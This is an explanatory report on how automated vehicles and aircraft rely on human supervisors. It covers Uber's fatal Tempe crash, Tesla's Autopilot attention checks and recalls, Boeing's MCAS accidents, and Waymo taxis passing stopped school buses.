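When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after introducing a tablet that made recording simpler. Using one person per car also let the company put more cars on the road. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, continued to use two people, according to Fortune (2019).

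The second person's main job had not been to prevent crashes, which may have made the position seem easier to cut. But a passenger can warn the driver about a pedestrian, and having a colleague in the car would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television. Removing the passenger also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet.

Nobody knows whether a second person in the car would have noticed Herzberg, especially if that person was typing. That uncertainty would have been a reason to measure how much the second person helped before removing them, but the NTSB report describes no such study.

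Uber could have compensated by checking on its drivers. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for her performance at the end of 2017.

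Occasional checks found eighteen violations, which should have been a warning about the whole arrangement. Uber had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager who might have recognised it. The head of operations was responsible for safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

Uber had a reason for each decision, whether radar interference, false alarms or the need for more cars, but together the decisions made the operator responsible for almost everything. The restricted emergency braking and the decision to disable City Safety both relied on her to take over. Because both depended on the same person looking at the road, they were not independent layers in the sense used for fuel tanks.

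After the crash, Uber put the second person back in its test cars and limited each driver to four hours at the wheel per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. With the old recordings, supervisors could at best have discovered the problem after the trip.

### Responsibility for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It said that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture.

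Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk also contributed to the crash, and the methamphetamine in her blood may have influenced it. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, but a decorative brick pattern there looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not requiring a safety application from companies that tested automated cars with a person inside. The state appears to have treated the operator as sufficient protection, much as Uber did.

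Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, prosecutors in another county charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

There is a good case for holding the operator responsible, since she knew the rules, had trained for this situation and would probably have prevented the death by doing her job. There is also a case for greater corporate responsibility, because Uber could foresee such behaviour, had already caught other operators doing it and had removed several safeguards that might have made it less dangerous. The two positions are compatible. Punishing the operator may deter others from using a phone while supervising, but only Uber could re-enable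 the Volvo's emergency braking.

In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg objected to the word "accident" and called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He blamed the operator's complacency but also saw complacency in Uber's decision to remove the observer because things were going well.

### Tesla and the problem of keeping drivers attentive

Uber was supervising a few hundred trained employees, whereas Tesla relies on the owners of millions of cars. Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to other traffic, but the person at the wheel must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this level 2 automation. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, has the same requirement despite its name, to which Tesla now adds "Supervised".

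Tesla checked drivers' attention partly by sensing their hands on the steering wheel, a method some drivers found easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). Hands on the wheel are also weak evidence that a driver is looking at the road. In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a part.

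Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA that the agency describes in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that didn't require a garage visit. According to the recall report quoted by Teslarati, the update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and eventually suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

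Four months later, the agency opened a new investigation into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving updated cars and concerns from preliminary tests. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, in tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no change in when warnings began after the update. The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence about effectiveness because they leave out any crashes that the update prevented. The test result is stronger evidence of a gap, but only for cars whose camera cannot see the driver.

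NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, nearly 99%, had received the update by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay attention. NHTSA does not appear to have closed or escalated its investigation of the remedy by late 2026.

The agency has meanwhile pursued other cases about Full Self-Driving. One covers 2.9 million cars and concerns reports that they ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The agency was examining 62 complaints by December 2025, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. Regulators say many drivers reported no warning before the car behaved erratically.

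Another investigation concerns fog, glare and other conditions that impair the cameras. In March 2026, the agency moved it to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly because the cameras were not detecting hazards. If the car relies on its cameras to detect when it needs the driver's help, poor visibility can disable both the driving and the warning, a problem similar to that of the fuel tank whose alarm depended on the faulty gauge. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

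Some investigations have gone in Tesla's favour. In April 2026, NHTSA closed a case about a feature that lets owners move parked cars remotely, having found about 100 mostly minor crashes and no injuries (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). The NTSB found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Better monitoring of where drivers look would not necessarily prevent a crash like that.

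The original problem persists, though. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress asked the agency to act on drivers who sleep at the wheel while using the systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Two months later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more deadly crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly in use. Its reported use does not establish that the software caused the crashes, and redactions in the federal records make it harder for outsiders to judge what the car and the driver each did.

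## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the assumed protection against faulty software

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners were alert and had their hands on the controls, unlike the supervising driver in Tempe, who was looking away from the road. The pilots still could not provide the protection the aircraft's designers expected of them. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

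In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS used no machine learning. It followed fixed rules that programmers had written for when to act, and on both flights it acted as they had specified.

### How MCAS worked

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), the Indonesian transport safety agency's final report on Lion Air 610, explains why Boeing added MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Certification rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots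 could switch to it without simulator training.

MCAS moved the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces called elevators on the tailplane's rear edge. The whole tailplane can also tilt. To "trim" the aircraft, pilots tilt the tailplane, usually with electric switches on the control wheel, until they no longer have to push or pull on the column.

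The original version of MCAS followed these steps:

1. A vane on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. Two flight control computers took turns running MCAS, one per flight, and each used only the vane on its own side.
2. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down.
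3. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS tilted the tailplane back.
4. If a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped and reset. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

With a faulty vane, the measured angle stayed high whatever the aircraft did, so MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after each correction by the pilot. Boeing had assumed that pilots would restore the trim completely each time. If they restored only part of it, the next push started from a worse position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MCAS tilts the tailplane by 2.5° and the pilot reverses 1.5°. Each round leaves the aircraft 1° further out of trim, and after four rounds it is close to the tailplane's nose-down limit of 4.2°.

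On earlier 737s, pilots could stop any electric nose-down trim by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down at moments when a pilot might be pulling it up. Pilots could still disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers, but they first had to realise that the trim was the problem.

### The pilot in the safety assessment

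Aircraft engineers classify a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The category determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse its causes. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which meant that it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions about pilots that Boeing used in this assessment:

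- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

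The classification strongly influenced the design. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the vanes on the MAX failed about once in a million hours, based on a single failure in a young fleet. The longer record of the 737 includes 25 stall warnings, mostly due to vane failures, in more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly one in 10 million. On either estimate, a single vane easily met the limit for a major failure. For a hazardous failure, the first estimate is ten times the limit and the second is borderline, and KNKT notes that designers generally use two sensors in such cases. Because of the "major" classification, Boeing also did not have to do two detailed analyses of how MCAS might fail, one of which could have drawn attention to its dependence on one vane.

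The label depended on the pilots, but nobody had to estimate how often pilots would make a mistake. According to KNKT, the probability calculation does not include human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to deal with a failure. The usual figure for fuel depot operators is one failure in 10. That may be too pessimistic for airline pilots, who train regularly for emergencies, but Boeing's assessment in effect gave them a failure rate of zero.

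Boeing also allowed pilots very little time to respond. KNKT says the company followed FAA guidance in assuming that they would do so within three seconds. In tests described in related guidance on autopilots, the pilot recognises a failure, deliberately waits at least three seconds and then has to be able to recover. This delay allows for some slowness in reacting, but not for a pilot who reacts in time and does the wrong thing, or only part of the right thing.

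If a fault continued, Boeing assumed that the crew would recognise it as "runaway" trim, in which the tailplane keeps moving without a command. Pilots memorise the response, which is to hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. A typical runaway is continuous, but when the pilots used their trim switches, MCAS stopped and stayed off for the next five seconds, so they could easily think they had solved the problem.

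### Four times the authority

When Boeing's pilots first assessed MCAS in a simulator in 2012, it could tilt the tailplane by at most 0.6° per activation. In March 2016, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5° at low speeds, because flight tests had shown that MCAS needed to move the tailplane further at those speeds. After the change, two uncorrected activations were enough to move the tailplane as far as it could go.

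Boeing reviewed the hazard and kept it in the same category. It reasoned that an unwanted activation was most serious at high speed, where the limit had barely changed, and it rated the low-speed case as minor. KNKT's report gives conflicting accounts of the evidence for this assessment. According to one passage, pilots evaluated the full low-speed movement of 2.5° in the simulator, but according to another, they never simulated it.

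Boeing did not test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and decided that several would be no worse than one, since the crew would retrim after each. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes the same observation from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries. The reasoning is valid only if pilots retrim completely. Otherwise the activations add up, and a larger limit makes them add up faster.

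Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the larger movement but did not update its safety assessment of the tailplane system, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. From March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the training on differences from the previous model. It argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it and that existing procedures covered a malfunction. The FAA agreed. The safety assessment therefore relied on pilots to handle a malfunction in a system they had not been told about.

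### What the crews faced

On Lion Air 610, the left vane read about 21° too high, which caused several problems before MCAS activated. As the aircraft took off, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display, and the crew received warnings that the two pilots' instruments disagreed.

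None of the warnings identified the vane as the cause. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an alert when the two vanes' readings differed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

MCAS first acted when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, within the assumed three seconds, but MCAS kept tilting the tailplane for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. After the second activation, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. The crew had no way of knowing this and retracted the flaps again.

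MCAS then acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming against MCAS, while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer did not trim enough. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the rules allow for a short effort with both hands, and the crew could no longer maintain altitude.

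A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely.

| Flight | Trim switches | Cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Countered repeated activations | Used after 12 activations | Landed in Jakarta |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 activations, the last few only partly | Not used | Crashed |
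| Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 | Countered the first activation partly and the second fully, but the aircraft stayed out of trim | Used after the second activation, then apparently reversed | Crashed |

Even the successful crew needed about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and use the cutout switches, and they had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The assumed reaction time was roughly right for the first pull on the column on both Lion Air flights, but far too short for diagnosing the problem.

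The Ethiopian crew reached the cutout switches sooner, but these switches stop MCAS by disconnecting the trim motor, which also disables the pilots' electric trim. The pilots then have to turn a wheel beside their seats by hand. At high speed, the air pressing on a tailplane that is far out of trim can make this wheel very hard to turn. The NTSB's account shows that the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, but it gives no measurement of the force on the wheel.

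About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the pilots had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots remained responsible for the tailplane, but to move it electrically they had to reconnect the software that kept pushing the nose down. This is a clear case of the authority mismatch in the York framework.

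### Tests without the alarms

In September 2019, before either country had published its final report, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. Its main criticism concerned the simulator tests behind the "major" rating, in which Boeing's engineers moved the tailplane as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the column getting heavier. But the engineers did not simulate the false vane reading that would cause the movement, so the pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting instruments.

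These tests could show whether a pilot who was free to concentrate on the tailplane could counter it, but not whether a pilot would recognize it as the most urgent of several problems. On the accident flights, the stick shaker may also have hidden a clue. KNKT thinks its noise could have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing redo the assessments that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, this time considering all the alerts that might accompany a failure. Boeing would then have to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also asked the FAA to require the same of other manufacturers of large passenger aircraft and to alert foreign regulators. It recommended developing better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and requiring their use. The last two recommendations were to set standards for systems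 that show a crew which action is most urgent, and to require that these systems be installed.

The problem was already well known. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB compared the two accidents with the 2009 loss of Air France 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed sensors.

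### Crew training and maintenance

Another explanation puts more blame on the airlines. On this view, a properly repaired vane would have prevented the Lion Air accident, and a better crew would have survived even with the faulty vane. The official Indonesian report offers considerable support for this view. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, the report lists nine contributing factors and describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required other failures.

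KNKT found that a repair company may have miscalibrated the vane that an engineer fitted to the aircraft the day before the crash. When the NTSB and Boeing later repeated the installation test with a deliberately misaligned vane, the test exposed the error. The engineer said that his own test had been satisfactory, but the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. The captain who flew the aircraft the evening before the crash reported that the instruments disagreed, but he did not mention the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches, the details most likely to have kept the aircraft on the ground.

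The crew of flight 610 also made mistakes. The first officer did not carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed when the captain asked for them, and the captain did not notice. They barely discussed what the aircraft was doing, and the captain's training record had noted a need for better teamwork.

These failings help to explain why one crew landed the aircraft and the next crashed. They do not justify the safety assessment, because the rules required pilots to be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill. The design also contributed to some of the failings. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made the fault harder for both pilots and maintenance staff to diagnose. Nor can Lion Air's maintenance explain the Ethiopian crash, which involved another airline and a vane that failed differently, jumping to a false reading shortly after take-off.

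The Ethiopian crew's role is more contentious. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that told pilots to treat repeated nose-down trim from a false vane reading as a runaway, using the cutout switches to turn off electric trim and leaving it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian pilots turned it off but apparently turned it back on. This counts against them, although they were struggling to hold the nose up and electric trim was the quickest way to relieve the force.

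Ethiopia's final report gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false reading (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB (2022) complained that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance, and took the unusual step of publishing its comments on the draft after Ethiopia left them out. A month later, the NTSB (2023) published further comments questioning several findings in the final report. French investigators also published criticisms. The NTSB's 2019 account also attributes the nose-down movements to MCAS, so the dispute is about how much the crew contributed, not whether the software malfunctioned.

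### The redesign and the rules since

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*. The FAA (2022) listed the single vane and the repeated activations as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesign. Boeing changed MCAS in three ways, which Boeing described in its response to the Lion Air report:

- MCAS activates only if both vanes agree.
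- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- Pilots can always override its maximum movement with the control column.

The first change protects against a single faulty vane, but both vanes could still give the same wrong reading, for example if ice jammed them in similar positions. The other two changes limit the consequences of such a failure. They also make the pilots' task much easier, because pilots can keep control by pulling on the column, which the pilots on the Lion Air flights did instinctively, without first working out what has gone wrong.

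According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the review also required Boeing to explain how its hazard assessments, which start from what could happen to the aircraft, fit together with analyses that start from individual failures. Because MCAS was originally rated "major", Boeing had been able to skip much of the analysis of individual failures for that system.

The general rules have changed more slowly. The rules in 2019 already required alerts to help a crew identify a problem and choose the right action, even when several alerts appeared together. But FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and it did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant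 changes to existing designs assume realistic pilot response times.

More than two years later, GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, was still making recommendations on crew assumptions, response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests. The FAA's system safety rules, revised in 2024, still rely on crews to take corrective action once the aircraft has warned them. It is less clear whether the rules in force in 2026 require manufacturers to test that action with every accompanying alarm, as the NTSB recommended. Without such a test, a manufacturer could lengthen the assumed three-second response time and still not know whether ordinary pilots would choose the right response.

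## Waymo, school buses and closed roads: signals made for human drivers

When a school bus in the United States stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop for it, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In a driverless taxi, software rather than a person has to respond to the lights and the sign.

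Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. During the school year that began in August 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly filmed the taxis driving past extended stop arms. Waymo's automated driving system relies heavily on machine learning, but the company does not explain in its recall reports which of the errors below came from trained programs and which from rules that engineers wrote.

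### What the signals assume about a driver

A school bus can hide a child crossing in front of it until the last moment, so the law requires drivers to stop even if they see no one. Several measures support that law, and each assumes something about the driver.

| Measure | How it protects children | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing red lights | They tell drivers to stop | The driver sees them and knows what they mean on a school bus |
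| Stop arm | It repeats the instruction beside the passing traffic | The driver knows to wait until it folds away, unlike at an ordinary stop sign |
| Crossing control arm | It swings out from the front of the bus and makes children walk further ahead, where the bus driver can see them | Other traffic has already stopped |
| Camera on the bus | It records vehicles that pass | The number plate leads to somebody who can change how the vehicle is driven |
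| Fine | It makes passing a bus expensive | Whoever pays will remember it at the next bus |

Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out likely violations, a contractor's staff review the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the district's assistant police chief says about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

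That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the cameras would rarely catch the same driver twice in a few months even if drivers learned nothing from the fines. The district also says violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before the cameras to a little over 7,000. This would be better evidence of learning if the newer figure covers a full year, but neither outlet makes that clear.

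### The record in Austin and Atlanta

The federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. The car then drove around the front of the bus while children were getting off, passing the crossing control arm and then the stop arm on the other side.

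ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. Waymo may well be right about the visibility, but a human driver who sees children climbing out of a school bus can guess that the stop arm is out without seeing it. Engineers have to supply that context to a self-driving car.

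NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyer wrote that Waymo's cars had committed 19 school bus violations since the first week of classes in August. Five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since Waymo didn't finish installing it on every affected car until 17 November. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* quotes the letter's estimate of 1.5 violations a week.

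The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall.

A violation on 1 December was harder to attribute to an unfinished update. The district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), said the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute and students were boarding when the car went past.

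In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Waymo later described it as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Tests like this can show whether a car recognises a particular bus's lights, but a car park has little of the traffic that surrounds a bus on the road. The violations continued, and the district had recorded 24 by mid-January.

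On 19 December, a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of the 22 recordings made by then. None of the reports describes an injury at a bus.

Atlanta had six recorded cases by early December and nine by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

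The update seems to have reduced violations in Austin but not ended them. The school district's cameras caught another five in the eight weeks after its letter, and schools were probably closed for about two of those weeks. The rate therefore fell from 1.5 violations per school week to a little under one, though some of that drop could be chance because the numbers are so small.

### The rule about blocking a bus

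Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, attributes the problem to software designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

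This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the new predictions led cars to calculate wrongly that they were in the way.

The world model was wrong about whether the car was blocking anyone, and the decision rules gave this error priority over a flashing red light. A human driver can also misjudge whether a bus driver wants to move, but would be unlikely to conclude that a bus with its stop arm out was waiting for traffic to pass. The update made staying stopped for the bus the first priority.

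Waymo owns all 3,067 affected vehicles and had already updated them, so the recall mainly put the defect on the public record.

The defect explains only part of the record. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's school district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven apparently fell outside that group. Its count began in August, several weeks before Waymo broadly deployed the faulty release in mid-September. Blad dates Atlanta's count from May 2025, before that release existed. The update may have worked as Waymo designed it to and still left other reasons for a car to pass a bus.

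As a precaution, Atlanta's schools told bus drivers to wait for a Waymo car to stop completely before opening the doors, according to MotorBiscuit's *Atlanta Public Schools records Waymo driverless cars ignoring stopped buses*, which cites Axios. This gives bus drivers another task. It protects children from a car that never stops, but offers much less protection against the defect Waymo described, in which a car stops properly and then sets off again.

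### What the recall query does and does not establish

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy, in this case an update, was adequate. The agency has not found that the update failed.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing, which says that the agency identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that most happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, fewer than the district's own count, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents.

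In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026". This is consistent with the agency's account, since most of the incidents could have come after the update and still have ended by March.

Neither statement shows how well the cars behave now. The agency's finding that most incidents came after the update compares the months before it with almost a year after it. Waymo may also have found more incidents once investigators asked it to report them. In Austin's public count, most violations came before the update, so the agency's figures probably include cases from other places or from Waymo's own records.

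A citation requires a bus with a camera, a reviewer who forwards the footage and a police officer who agrees. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and went past a stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this event, the first the company attributes to the defect, but nobody issued a citation for it. Seven months without a citation is encouraging, although schools are closed for part of that time.

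### A wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, after the update and the recall, a Waymo car in Austin at first responded correctly to a school bus that was loading students, but passed it after a person gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video.

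At about 7:55, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop. It was light out and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The events then followed in this order:

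1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, staff at a distance who answer an automated vehicle's questions, with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
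6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and people were driving five of them. Nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer or said what the agent could see. The lights may have been hard to see in the video, because a strobing light is dark for part of each cycle and a still image or a poor connection might not show it. The agent may also have looked at the wrong vehicle, or noticed four cars driving past and assumed that the signals were off. These explanations are guesses. A better picture would help if the lights were hard to see, but it would do little for an agent who was influenced by the other drivers.

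NHTSA had asked Waymo about remote assistance before the incident, in a letter dated 3 December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). It asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance in the earlier incidents and an account of how Waymo designs the agents' interface.

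The agent was asked about the bus's signals but not whether it was safe to go, yet the car drove on after the answer. A driver at the scene who was unsure whether the lights were on could wait a few seconds, look for children or watch for the stop arm to fold away.

A wrong "No" is also much more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the taxi past children instead of making it wait, for a minute at most, for a bus that isn't loading anyone. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No", or keep the taxi stationary while its own sensors detect any sign of an active stop arm. Either would cause some needless waiting, and a second agent looking at the same unclear video would add little.

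The supervising driver in Tempe failed to watch. Here the remote agent did respond when asked, but gave an answer that replaced a safe action with an unsafe one. The recall would not have prevented this, because its remedy dealt with the rule about blocking priority vehicles. A power cut in 2025 raised the separate problem of how remote assistance copes when many cars need help at once.

### Fining a fleet

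A human driver who gets a $300 fine feels the loss a little and may remember it at the next school bus. The fine also serves as a warning to other drivers who hear about it. When the car belongs to Waymo, the company gets the fine. Twenty-four such fines total $7,200, which is unlikely to affect the decisions of an Alphabet subsidiary, and no individual driver learns anything from them.

The footage may matter more than the fines, because it shows engineers a case that their software got wrong, and a correction can then reach every car. Austin would have to fine thousands of human drivers separately for a similar effect. Updating software is also faster than retraining people. Waymo decided on its update on 30 October and had installed it on more than 3,000 cars within 18 days.

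Errors spread the same way. The August release gave the defect to every car in the fleet, including those that had never passed a school bus, whereas a human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to other drivers overnight.

Assistant chief Pickford gave the 98% figure in response to the objection that 24 violations are very few compared with more than 7,000. He argued that most people stop after one citation and Waymo had not. If all of Waymo's cars count as one driver because they run the same software, that driver is a persistent offender. But it also drives two million miles a week, as much as thousands of ordinary motorists, and a fair comparison would account for both facts.

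Courts can also take away a persistent offender's licence. The closest equivalent for a fleet is to restrict where or when it operates, as the Austin district requested. The district could threaten legal action, but it evidently could not make Waymo comply.

Waymo has some case for refusing. The request covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. If Waymo's cars really injure fewer people than human drivers do, sending its passengers to other cars might cause more harm than it prevented. But the drivers of those cars would not all share one fault, and the restriction was to last only until Waymo showed that it had dealt with the problem.

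### Cones and closed ramps

Traffic cones are another signal that depends on the driver, since a car can easily pass between them. Waymo recalled its software again in June 2026 because cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, according to the regulator's acknowledgement (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

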